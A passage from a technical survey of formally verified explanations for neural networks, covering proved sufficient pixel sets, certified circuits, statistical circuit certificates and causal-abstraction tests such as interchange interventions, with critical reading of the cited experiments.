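*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied the deletion algorithm to image classifiers, with pixels as features. It tested pixels in order of sensitivity, starting with those whose alteration lowers the model's confidence least. On handwritten digits of 784 pixels (the MNIST data set), with ε at 5% of the brightness range, the explanations kept 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 when pixels were tested in random order, and took about three minutes each. On traffic signs of 1,024 pixels (GTSRB), with ε at only 0.5%, the explanations kept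 357 pixels and took about 14 minutes each.

A person would not have picked some of these pixels. The explanation for a "2" includes parts of the black background, because white pixels there could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. A method that highlights only the visible strokes would miss these background pixels.

Wu and colleagues compared their tool with Anchors, which uses sampling to look for a set of features that nearly always determines the prediction. Anchors took 13 seconds per digit and kept 495 pixels. When they replaced all the other pixels with parts of other images, a thousand times per digit, the prediction stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 explanations. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anchors because the proofs cover only changes of up to 5%, while pasting in another image can turn a black pixel white. The proved explanations are not guaranteed to pass this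 test either.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods more fairly by testing sufficiency within the same small region for each. Anchors' sets were sufficient for 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the photographs of animals and vehicles in the CIFAR-10 data set.

The paper's main contribution is a way to run most of the queries on a smaller network. The program merges neurons that behave similarly and replaces exact outputs with intervals wide enough to cover the resulting error. Any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original. When a proof fails, the program runs the counterexample through the original network. If the prediction changes, the feature stays in the explanation. Otherwise, the program restores some of the merged neurons and tries again. The smaller network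 starts with 10% of the neurons and can grow to the full network if necessary.

| Images | Pixels kept at time limit, original network | Pixels kept at time limit, merged networks | Full run, original network | Full run, merged networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (limit 100 s) | 409 of 784 | 204 | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 (limit 1,000 s) | 449 of 1,024 | 308 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| Traffic signs (limit 10,000 s) | 502 of 1,024 | 231 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

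The smaller explanations in the table result from the time limit. Given enough time, both procedures arrive at the same set, so merging only saves time. The run times also don't follow the size of the network. With merging, the traffic-sign network, which has about 600,000 weights, took almost nine times as long as the CIFAR-10 network, which has just over four million. The traffic-sign network's ε was ten times as large (0.01 against 0.001), which probably accounts for much of the difference.

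Other work reduces the number of queries. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, a successor to VeriX, and reports smaller explanations and shorter run times. VeriX+ uses binary search to free runs of consecutive pixels with a single proof. Boumazouza and colleagues free pixels in batches without a fixed order. Their program computes a linear upper bound on how far each rival class's score can exceed the predicted class's. Each freed pixel adds its own worst-case contribution to the bound, so the program can free any batch whose total keeps every bound at or below zero. Adding the contributions accounts for the pixels' combined effects, which checking each pixel separately would miss.

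They used this as a first stage before VeriX+. On a convolutional network for digits, the average explanation shrank from 160 pixels to 114, and the time fell from 57 seconds to 34. On a fully connected network for traffic signs, the time fell from 56 seconds to 9, but the explanation grew from 313 pixels to 333. The claim of consistently smaller explanations therefore holds for three of the four networks they compared.

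The largest network in this group of experiments has about 230,000 ReLU neurons and 17 million parameters. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) ran the deletion algorithm on it with a limit of 60 seconds per query. For digits with ε = 0.25, the algorithm took about four hours per image and kept 452 of 784 pixels. It kept every one of them because the verifier ran out of time, not because it found a counterexample, so the experiment gives no evidence that these pixels matter. De Palma et al. describe one such explanation as "too large to be meaningful".

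To address this, they put the unresolved pixels in a separate category and let them vary too in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The total hardly changed, at 457 pixels, but 207 of them now had a counterexample, and the time fell to about 75 minutes. These figures are averages over only three images. Such a counterexample may also depend on changes to unresolved pixels, so it is weaker evidence that a pixel is necessary than one from the standard algorithm.

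Progress is clearer on small networks. For a network with 100 hidden neurons and traffic signs as inputs, De Palma and colleagues cut the average time to compute an explanation from 477 seconds to 30, with explanations of the same size. They did this by reusing work from one query to the next, including the verifier's earlier splits of the problem into cases.

A different architecture can make the problem much easier. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds the results, so a verifier can work on functions of a single variable. For these models, *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) presents an algorithm whose number of queries grows only logarithmically with the number of features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends the approach to models with some feature interactions, but notes that "existing verifiers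 still do not scale to state-of-the-art neural networks".

### Proved reasons can be too large to read

A list of 181 pixels can be read as a picture if the pixels form a recognisable shape, but a list of 181 facts about a loan applicant would be useless. Marques-Silva argues against redundant explanations from decision trees on the grounds that people can relate only a small number of concepts to one another. This limit applies equally to proved explanations. A minimal set of features contains nothing superfluous, but if the prediction depends on hundreds of features, every sufficient reason will be long.

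Probabilistic versions give shorter reasons, but without certainty. They require only that the prediction stays the same with probability at least p when the features outside S take random values. For "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)" at (1, 1, 1), with all values equally likely, fixing feature 1 alone preserves the prediction with probability 3/4, so with p = 0.75 the reason shrinks from two features to one. Wu and colleagues regard such guarantees as compromised, which may rule them out for an aircraft or a medical device, but probably not for a customer who wants to know the main reason for a refusal.

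Minimal sets also become harder to find, because fixing more features can now lower the probability of the prediction. With nothing fixed, the four-feature classifier from the Shapley example outputs 0 with probability 13/16, or about 0.81. With one or two of the first three features fixed at 1 and the rest free, the probability is only 0.75, and with all three fixed it is 1. Suppose p = 0.8. Starting from all four features, the deletion algorithm frees feature 4 and then stops at {1, 2, 3}, because freeing any one of these lowers the probability to 0.75. But the empty set also passes the test, since its probability is about 0.81. Removing features one at a time is therefore no longer enough to establish minimality, and a program has to search more widely or return a set that may be much too large.

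One can also keep the proof and make it easier to read. Wu and colleagues colour each pixel by the largest ε at which it can be free, so that the pixels that tolerate the least change stand out. For one image of a zero, the resulting map shows the digit's outline, although no pixel is needed at ε = 1%. Another option is to train the network itself to output short reasons.

### Proofs about inputs that never occur

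Some features in a sufficient reason may serve only to exclude impossible cases, such as the ten-year-old with a mortgage. Background knowledge about what is possible enters the definition as a constraint K on the inputs:

for every input x that satisfies K: if x_i = v_i for all i in S, then κ(x) = c.

Suppose that x₂ and x₃ are never both 0 in the running example. Then feature 1 alone is sufficient, because x₂ or x₃ is always 1. If the definition of a contrastive explanation includes the same constraint, {2, 3} no longer qualifies, because it relied on an impossible input. Only {1} remains, and the duality still holds. Any set that was sufficient without K is sufficient with it, so a constraint can shorten the smallest reason but never lengthen it.

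This choice can also affect how reliable informal methods appear. Marques-Silva reports a test of Anchors on boosted trees, classifiers that add up the outputs of many decision trees. A logic solver found that 80.5% of the explanations were incorrect on an adult income data set and 99.7% on a German credit data set, but only 3% on a lending data set. The test treated every combination of features as possible. He acknowledges this as a possible criticism and cites later work in which the results were less negative on average once the researchers added background knowledge inferred from data. So part of the high failure rate came from inputs that may never occur.

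K is much harder to write down for images. Wu and colleagues address unrealistic inputs by limiting the proof to images within ε of the actual input, but this limit poorly describes what a camera can record. Most images within ε of a photograph of a road sign differ from it by a faint random pattern that no real scene would produce, while a photograph of the same sign in the rain may lie far outside the limit.

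A constraint inferred from data can also be wrong. If K excludes a combination that later occurs, the proof doesn't apply to that case, and the user may not notice unless the system checks each new input against K. An attacker who can choose the inputs may also use combinations that never occur naturally, so the unconstrained definition may be better for security applications.

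## How can part of a network be certified to do the work of the whole?

A sufficient reason is a set of input features that fixes a prediction. Similarly, a circuit is a set of neurons, filters or attention heads that is enough to produce a network's output. The usual way to find one is to remove components one at a time, run what remains on some sample inputs, and keep each removal that hardly changes the output. The resulting circuit agrees with the network on the samples, but this does not prove that it agrees on other inputs.

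Three neurons are enough to show why. The expression

b(x) = 100 · [ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.6)]

is zero up to x = 0.4, rises to 10 at 0.5, and is zero again from 0.6 onwards. Suppose a network computes x + b(x) and a circuit leaves out these three neurons. The circuit is exactly right at 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, but wrong by 10 at 0.5. More samples would expose this spike, but other weights produce a narrower one.

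A limit on how steeply the outputs can change would help to bound the error between tested inputs. If the difference between the circuit's output and the network's changes by at most L per unit of x, and the two agree at points spaced w apart, then they differ by at most Lw/2 between those points. But for an image of 784 pixels, even two sample values per pixel would require testing 2^784 inputs.

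Random samples support a weaker claim. If a circuit agrees with the network on 1,000 randomly drawn inputs, then with 95% confidence it disagrees on less than 0.3% of the distribution, provided that nobody used those inputs to choose the circuit. The circuit may still disagree with the network on rare inputs, and an attacker could search for them.

### Two kinds of robustness

Hadad and colleagues replace the samples with a continuous region and use a verifier to cover all of it. Let f_C(z | α) be the output of circuit C on input z when the components outside C have the values α. For a fixed α, the circuit is input-robust over a region Z, with tolerance δ, if

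|f_C(z | α) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z.

In practice, Z contains all images within ε of a few given ones.

Verifiers normally analyse one network, but this condition compares two. The siamese encoding therefore places a copy of the circuit next to the network and feeds both the same input, forming one larger network with two sets of outputs. The specification limits the difference between these outputs. In the earlier example f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), setting the second neuron to zero leaves a difference of ReLU(x − 1). The first neuron alone is therefore input-robust over [0, 1] with δ = 0, but over [0, 2] only if δ is at least 1.

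Zero is an arbitrary choice for α, and the network may never produce it. Patching robustness therefore fixes the input x and varies the values outside the circuit:

|f_C(x | α) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every α that the network produces outside C on some input in Z.

The encoding again has two branches. The network runs on an input z from Z, the circuit runs on x, and extra connections copy the network's activations outside C into the circuit. In the example, if x = 0.5 and Z = [0, 2], the second neuron can have any value from 0 to 1, so the circuit's output ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, while the network's output is 0.5. Setting the neuron to zero would have made the circuit's output 0.5 as well and hidden its dependence on that neuron. A version with three branches varies the input and the activations outside C together.

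### Four grades of minimality

The whole network passes all these tests, so a useful circuit must also be small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a network of six nodes. The network combines the nodes by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. For binary inputs x₁ and x₂, the nodes are

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂ = 0.

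The equal nodes cancel in pairs, so the network outputs x₂. A removed node counts as 0, and a circuit is faithful here if it outputs x₂ for all four inputs.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | Why it misses the next grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some single node breaks it | All six nodes | v₆ can go |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | v₂ and v₃ can go together |
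| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | {v₂, v₄} | {v₁} is smaller |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | {v₁} | – |

Hadad and colleagues give {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as their example of the weakest grade, but this circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five nodes breaks it.

### Greedy search and monotonicity

The greedy algorithm applies the deletion algorithm for features to the components of a network, from the last layer to the first. For n components, this takes n verifier calls. A component kept early may become unnecessary after later removals, so a more thorough version repeats the pass until nothing changes, which guarantees local minimality with at most n(n + 1)/2 calls. A binary search takes about log₂ n calls and guarantees quasi-minimality. For a network of 34 neurons, the three methods need 34, at most 595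 and about 6 calls, respectively.

In the XOR example, greedy search removes only v₆, whatever order it tries the nodes in, because removing any other single node changes the output. It returns five nodes, although one would be enough. Binary search removes blocks of nodes. If it starts from v₆, it happens to find {v₁, v₂, v₃} in two calls, but if it starts from v₁, it returns all six nodes.

Greedy search does badly here because {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not, so adding a component can break a faithful circuit. A test of faithfulness is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks it. With a monotonic test, a single greedy pass always returns a subset-minimal circuit. To see why, suppose the result C contained a smaller faithful circuit C′, and let c be a component in C but not in C′. When the algorithm tested removing c, the remaining components included all of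 C′, so by monotonicity they formed a faithful circuit. The algorithm would then have removed c, which contradicts c being in C.

The test for sufficient reasons is monotonic, meaning that a set of features that passes still passes when more features are added. The test of a circuit with zero patching is not monotonic. Hadad and colleagues give the example ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, where removing one of the two cancelling neurons changes the network's output but removing both does not.

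They prove that the combined test, which varies the input over Z and the outside values over those produced on a region Z′, is monotonic if Z′ contains Z and the network's activations on Z′ are closed under concatenation. Closure means that if one part of the network takes certain values on one input in Z′, and another part takes certain values on another, then some single input in Z′ produces both. Closure matters because a component added to the circuit computes its own value while the rest of the outside keeps values from another input. If a single input in Z′ could produce this mixture, the smaller circuit has already passed a test with the same values.

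The first condition is easy to meet, but the second is extremely hard to meet. Even the two-neuron network fails it on [0, 2], because the first neuron can be 0.5 and the second can be 1, but never on the same input. In a deeper network, the first layer determines the second, so every state of the first can be compatible with every state of the second only if the second layer is constant over the region. Taken literally, the condition excludes practically every network of interest.

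A stricter test would avoid the problem. Interval arithmetic can give each component a range that contains every value it can compute from inputs within their own ranges. The stricter test lets the components outside the circuit vary independently over these ranges. A component added to the circuit can then only produce values that the test already allowed, so the test is monotonic. It requires larger circuits, because it includes combinations of values that the network never produces.

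### A lower bound from blocking sets

Greedy search does not show whether a much smaller circuit exists elsewhere in the network. Blocking sets, which contain at least one component of every faithful circuit, can help determine this. If the test is monotonic, a set is blocking exactly when removing it from the full network breaks faithfulness, which takes one verifier call to check. The hitting-set duality for features then carries over to circuits, so a smallest faithful circuit is a smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set.

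Even an incomplete list of blocking sets gives a lower bound on the size of a faithful circuit. Suppose a program has found {a}, {b, c} and {b, d}. Every faithful circuit must contain a, and either b or both c and d, so it has at least two components. If {a, b} passes the test, no smaller faithful circuit exists. Finding a smallest hitting set is hard in general, but existing solvers can often do it.

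Without monotonicity, the lower bound can be far too high. In the XOR example, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ from the full network changes the output, so the program would list five blocking sets of one node each and give a lower bound of five nodes, although {v₁} is a faithful circuit with one node. The bound could also be too high if the program counted a timeout as a blocking set. In greedy search, timeouts only make the circuit larger.

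Hadad and colleagues tried the method on 50 images of handwritten digits and a network of 34 neurons. They tested removing up to three neurons at a time, which can take 6,579 verifier calls per image. No circuit was smaller than its bound, some greedy circuits matched theirs, and some of the hitting sets also passed the test. They do not report checking whether the activations met the closure condition, so these bounds depend on an assumption that probably fails.

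### Experiments on image networks

In their main experiments, Hadad and colleagues compared certified circuits with circuits found by sampling. Both methods used greedy search and set components outside the circuit to zero. For each circuit, they took three correctly classified images of the same class. The sampling method checked each removal on only those three images, while the certified method checked it on all images within ε of them. The circuit's logit for the correct class, which is the raw score before softmax, had to stay within δ of the network's. TaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway, outputs a single number, so the limit applied to that number.

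| Data (components) | ε | Sampled circuit: size | Sampled circuit: holds over the region | Certified circuit: size | Certified circuit: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (34 neurons) | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 (72 filters) | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs (48 filters) | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (8 filters) | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

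By construction, certified circuits always hold over the whole region. Sampling averaged at most about 0.3 seconds per circuit and still found most of the right components. On MNIST, the sampled circuit lacked about four of the certified circuit's neurons on average and had fewer than one extra.

The comparison understates how well sampling can work, because three images are a very small sample. A better baseline would also try random or adversarial images within the region before accepting a removal. It would find many of the same counterexamples with a fraction of the computation, though it could not prove that none were left.

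The second experiment fixed the images and varied the values of the components outside the circuit. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits with those components set to zero or to their mean over 100 training images. They then used the verifier to check these circuits against all the values that nearby images produce in the outside components.

| Data | Zero patching: size, share that holds | Mean patching: size, share that holds | Certified: size, time |
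|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0, 715 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6, 5,409 s |
| Traffic signs | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3, 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4, 176 s |

The percentages exclude circuits on which the verifier timed out, 31% of the cases for CIFAR-10. The certified CIFAR-10 circuits also kept 91% of the filters, so we learn little from them about which parts of the network matter.

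### Small regions and large circuits

The certified circuits grow quickly with the region. On MNIST, raising ε from 0.005 to 0.05 increased the average size from 14.5 of 34 neurons to 28.8. Each circuit also covers the neighbourhoods of only three images, so it is not a circuit for recognising a digit in general.

Input robustness also depends on the fixed patching values. Patching robustness removes this dependence, but its result depends instead on images almost identical to the one under test, which supply the values outside the circuit. The rest of the network therefore still carries nearly all its information about that image. This may explain why the certified MNIST circuits were smaller than those found with zero patching. An empty circuit once passed the combined test, and Hadad and colleagues excluded that case. Patching in activations from a quite different input is a harder test.

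A limit on the logit of the correct class does not constrain the other logits, so a certified circuit may still rank a different class first. Hadad and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with a limit of 4.0 on the change in every logit. The certified circuits then kept 28.1 of the 34 neurons, ten of which are output neurons. When they required only that the winning class stay ahead of the runner-up by half the original margin, the circuits kept 12.0 neurons.

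None of these sizes measures how well a person can understand the circuit. A list of 16 neurons does not show what any of them computes, and a larger circuit may be easier to follow if each part has a clear role. Hadad and colleagues report, as an informal observation on one image of a bird, that a filter found only in the certified circuit responded strongly to the area where an adversarial perturbation was concentrated.

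### Transformers

According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), this approach still works only on small models, because verification is hard to scale to modern transformers. The paper also notes that a certificate does not identify one true circuit, since several circuits may pass the same test.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tried to certify circuits in a model the size of GPT-2. The tasks included choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and between two types of closing bracket. The results support the warning about samples. A bracket circuit that was right on all 256 development prompts got only 247 of 256 fresh ones right. After a new search with 512 development prompts, the score was 255 of 256. In a third round, a quote circuit with 17 edges missed one of 512 fresh prompts, and the bracket circuit got all 512 right only by keeping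 all 144 attention heads.

Somani then changed the model to make a proof possible. He had already removed the normalisation layers, which rescale each vector by its own spread and are hard to verify. He replaced an attention head in the quote circuit with a short program that selects positions by an explicit rule, and retrained only parameters that have no effect when the program is switched off. The final circuit has three edges. A verifier proved in 67 seconds that the circuit outputs the right mark on all 1,280 listed prompts, and that each edge is necessary for some of them.

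The proof also covers small changes to the circuit's final vector r. The score of a token t is u_t · r + b_t, where u_t is a fixed vector and b_t is a number. If each entry of r changes by at most ε, the lead of the correct token y over its rival t shrinks by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of u_y − u_t. The circuit is therefore certain to still choose y exactly when the lead is larger than this bound, which was true for ε = 0.01 on every prompt.

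A proof adds most in the continuous part, since anyone could check the 1,280 decisions by running the circuit. Somani also reports a counterexample outside the list and makes no claim about the original, unmodified model. Even the modified model hardly depends on the program, since it still made the right choice on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with the program head and one other head switched off. When Somani switched off the whole circuit he had first selected, which included both heads, the model made only 710 right choices, little better than chance. The model therefore relies on parts of that circuit, but the certificate does not show that it relies on the program.

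### Statistical certificates

A different guarantee scales more easily because it doesn't require analysing the weights. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) asked whether a circuit would survive small changes to the set of examples used to find it. Their method deletes each example with probability p, runs any circuit-discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component in the circuit if the runs show, with 99.9% confidence, that the algorithm selects that component with a probability above a threshold τ.

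If someone replaces r of the examples, a run deletes all r of them with probability p^r, and then the replacement makes no difference. The probability of selection can therefore fall by at most 1 − p^r. With the settings used for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this probability stays above 0.55 after one replacement but could fall to 0.31 after two, so the certificate covers only one replacement.

*Certified Circuits* states in its theorem that the component's status stays the same, which is slightly too strong. If the algorithm drops a component whenever one particular example is present, adding that example lowers the probability of selecting it from 1 to 0.6. Most runs still select the component, but the method would no longer include it because 0.6 is below the threshold τ.

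Anani and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 and to ResNet-101, a large image classifier, using about 2.4 times as much computation as a single run of the discovery algorithm. In GPT-2, the certified circuit for working out which of two people a sentence refers to matched the accuracy of the uncertified one with 58% fewer edges.

However, a circuit can be stable without being faithful to the full network. The image experiments score each circuit on pictures of the one class it is meant to recognise, so a circuit that always named that class would score 100%. On unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full network 7%, so they must have disagreed on at least 87% of those images.

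## When is a simple algorithm a correct description of a network?

An algorithm specifies what the parts of a network compute, whereas a circuit only identifies which parts produce an output. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might compute S = a + b and then S + c, or T = b + c and then a + T. Both procedures give the right sum for every input, so inputs and outputs alone cannot show which one the network follows, or whether it follows either. Finding out requires changing a value inside the network and observing the effect on the output.

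Causal abstraction is a formal definition of this idea. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it for neural networks, drawing on earlier work by Beckers and Halpern. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm as a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. A map τ translates every state of the network into values for these variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then applying τ always gives the same result as applying τ and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm. This resembles inference equivariance, but also requires the results to agree after interventions.

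### Interchange interventions

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose the algorithm adds three numbers by computing S, the sum of the first two, and then adding the third. We run the algorithm on the base but replace S with its value from the source. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), S becomes 9, so the output is 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. We then run the network on the source, record the activations that supposedly hold S, and patch them into its run on the base. If the description is right, the network also outputs 12.

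The table shows what the patched network would output if those activations held something else. The base is (1, 2, 3) throughout.

| What the patched activations hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

An output of 12 with the source (4, 5, 6) rules out three of the alternatives but not b + c. Both a and c are larger by 3 in the source than in the base, so taking either one from the source along with b gives the same output. The source (4, 5, 7) gives different outputs for a + b and b + c. What the test can rule out therefore depends on which pairs of inputs the researcher chooses.

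Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ; V ← V(xᵢ′)) = A(xᵢ; S ← S(xᵢ′)) ].

f is the network, A is the algorithm, xᵢ is a base, xᵢ′ is a source, and V stands for the activations that supposedly hold S. The arrow means "replace with", and 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. An algorithm with several inner variables must also pass when we replace several of them at once, each with a value from its own source.

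If a, b and c are single digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, and a computer can check every pair. An IIA of 1 then proves that the network and the algorithm agree under every such swap. For a language model, researchers estimate IIA from a sample of pairs. A verifier could in principle cover a whole region of inputs, as it does for certified circuits, but the experiments below all use enumeration or sampling.

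### Searching for the variable

The test assumes that someone already knows which activations hold S, but a network may spread S over several neurons. Suppose two neurons have the values h₁ = a + b + c and h₂ = a + b − c, and the network outputs h₁. The values (h₁, h₂) are (6, 0) on the base input and (15, 3) on the source input. Patching h₁ changes the output to 15, and patching h₂ leaves it at 6, so neither neuron passes the test. S is half the sum of the two values, so it corresponds to a direction in the space of activations rather than to a single neuron. Similarly, c is half their difference. If we take S = 9 from the source, keep c = 3 from the base and convert back, we get h₁ = 9 + 3 = 12.

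Distributed alignment search, also from Geiger and colleagues, looks for such directions automatically. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number k of coordinates that should hold the variable. The program multiplies the layer's activations by an orthogonal matrix W, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. It replaces the first k coordinates with those from the source, undoes the multiplication, and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts W by gradient descent to minimise

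L = −Σ log p(y | base, patch),

where y is the output that the algorithm gives after the same swap, and p is the probability that the patched network assigns to y. The weights of the network stay fixed. The score that researchers report is the IIA on pairs that the program did not use to fit W.

The search may miss a direction that exists, so a poor score is weak evidence against the algorithm. A good score shows that some W makes the outputs match. Sutter and colleagues point out that the method treats this as sufficient evidence for the algorithm and mostly ignores what the rest of the map τ would look like.

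### Four axioms

IIA compares only outputs, so a network could pass even if its internal values do not correspond to the algorithm's steps. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes axioms that also compare the internal values. The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a theory of analysing programs by approximating their values. Interval arithmetic is a simple case of it.

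The researcher divides the network into components and the interpretation into the same number of steps. A function αᵢ reads the network's activations after component i and returns symbols a person can understand. A function γᵢ turns symbols into activations. Let Tᵢ(x) be the network's state after component i, Hᵢ(x) the interpretation's state after step i, hᵢ the step itself, and Rᵢ the part of the network after component i. Each condition in the table must hold for every i with probability at least 1 − ε over inputs x drawn from a stated distribution.

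| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(x) |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))) |
| Prefix replaceability | f(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(x))) |
| Component replaceability | f(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))))) |

For the addition network, equivalence means that α reads a + b after the first component. Replaceability means that computing a + b separately and writing it into the network with γ gives the same final answer.

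The prefix axioms test the interpretation when it is run from the start, while the component axioms test each step on the network's actual state. Both are necessary because errors add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole interpretation may be wrong on up to 50%, and with twenty steps the component tests no longer guarantee anything about the whole. Palumbo and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind usually omitted the prefix tests.

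They applied the axioms to a small transformer they had trained on 2-SAT. Each input is a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables. A clause joins two variables or their negations with "or", as in "x₀ or not x₃". The model must decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

In this interpretation, the first block of the transformer parses the text into clauses, and the hidden layer of the second block tries out the 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments. Of that layer's 512 neurons, 34 matter for the answer, and each responds to formulas that certain assignments satisfy. The output layer combines the neurons with "or", so one active neuron is enough for the answer "satisfiable".

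Palumbo and colleagues described the 34 neurons in two ways. In the simpler description, each neuron has a list of assignments and is active if at least one of them satisfies the formula. The more complex one uses a decision tree for each neuron, because some assignments make a neuron less active. The table gives 95% confidence upper limits on the error rates for the component axioms.

| Step | Internal state differs | Output changes when this step replaces the component |
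|---|---|---|
| Parse the clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Try assignments (decision trees) | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Try assignments (lists) | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Combine with "or" | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The lists describe the neurons less accurately than the trees do, yet they predict the output better. A test based on outputs alone would have favoured the less accurate description. The final "or" probably hides many of the errors, since a wrong value for one neuron doesn't change the output if another neuron is active. An error rate of 18.2% is also less bad than it looks, because a formula counts as an error if the description is wrong about even one of the 34 neurons.

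The definition requires the same ε for all four axioms, so for this interpretation ε must be at least 0.18 with the trees and 0.31 with the lists. Palumbo and colleagues do not say how large ε can be before an interpretation fails.

The results also depend on choices that the axioms don't specify. When γ writes an active neuron back into the network, it sets the neuron to 2, although α counts any value above 0.5 as active. Without this boost, the replacement changed the output on about 25% of formulas with the trees and 13% with the lists. γ also sets the unexplained remainder of the state to its average, whereas compact proofs must allow for the worst case.

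Another such choice is when to count two internal states as equal. Palumbo and colleagues tested Nanda and colleagues' interpretation of a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113 using sines and cosines. When they counted states with the same effect on later steps as equal, the interpretation matched the transformer perfectly. When they instead rounded the values of the second component to one decimal place, the upper limit on its error rate was 100%.

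### Counting the explanations that pass

More than one interpretation can pass such tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the standard tests single out one explanation, a property they call identifiability, after a similar concept in statistics. They used networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes the XOR of two bits.

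One of their two strategies starts with circuits that reproduce XOR perfectly when run without the rest of the network. They found 85 such circuits, then looked for ways to read each neuron in them as a logic gate. For example, a neuron with activation a + b takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It computes "a or b" if we count 1 and 2 as true, and "a and b" if we count only 2 as true. They kept a reading only if the later neurons could be read consistently with it. This left 45,543 readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

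The other strategy starts with algorithms. XOR can be written as 56 different formulas of limited depth using "and", "or" and "not". Méloux and colleagues picked two algorithms and searched for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. They found 159 placements with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. The counts fell when a network had to compute several gates at once, but only up to four gates.

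Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209. Each can be combined with all the earlier layers, so the full network has at least 3,209 circuits that pass.

Some of these explanations conflict less than one would think from the counts. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But if a network computes "a or b" twice, both placements are correct, though each is incomplete. Many of the 85 circuits presumably differ only in neurons that do nothing useful. The finding that two different algorithms both had an IIA of 1 is harder to dismiss.

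XOR is also an unusually weak test because two bits give only four inputs and, apart from noise, only 16 pairs of base and source. Tasks with more inputs offer more ways to tell algorithms apart, and the lower counts for networks with several gates are consistent with this. But larger networks have more places to put each algorithm. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger in a language model, where nobody can enumerate the candidates.

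### Non-linear maps

Distributed alignment search allows only orthogonal maps, but the definition of causal abstraction has no such restriction. Sutter and colleagues allow any reversible map, so that one can transform the activations, swap some coordinates and transform back. They prove that, under five assumptions, some such map gives a perfect match under all interchange interventions for any network and any algorithm for the same task.

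| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable | True of text and digital images |
| In every layer, different inputs give different activations | Almost surely true of a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding |
| In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold for language models in practice |
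| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order | Likely for large networks |
| The network solves the task | True only after successful training |

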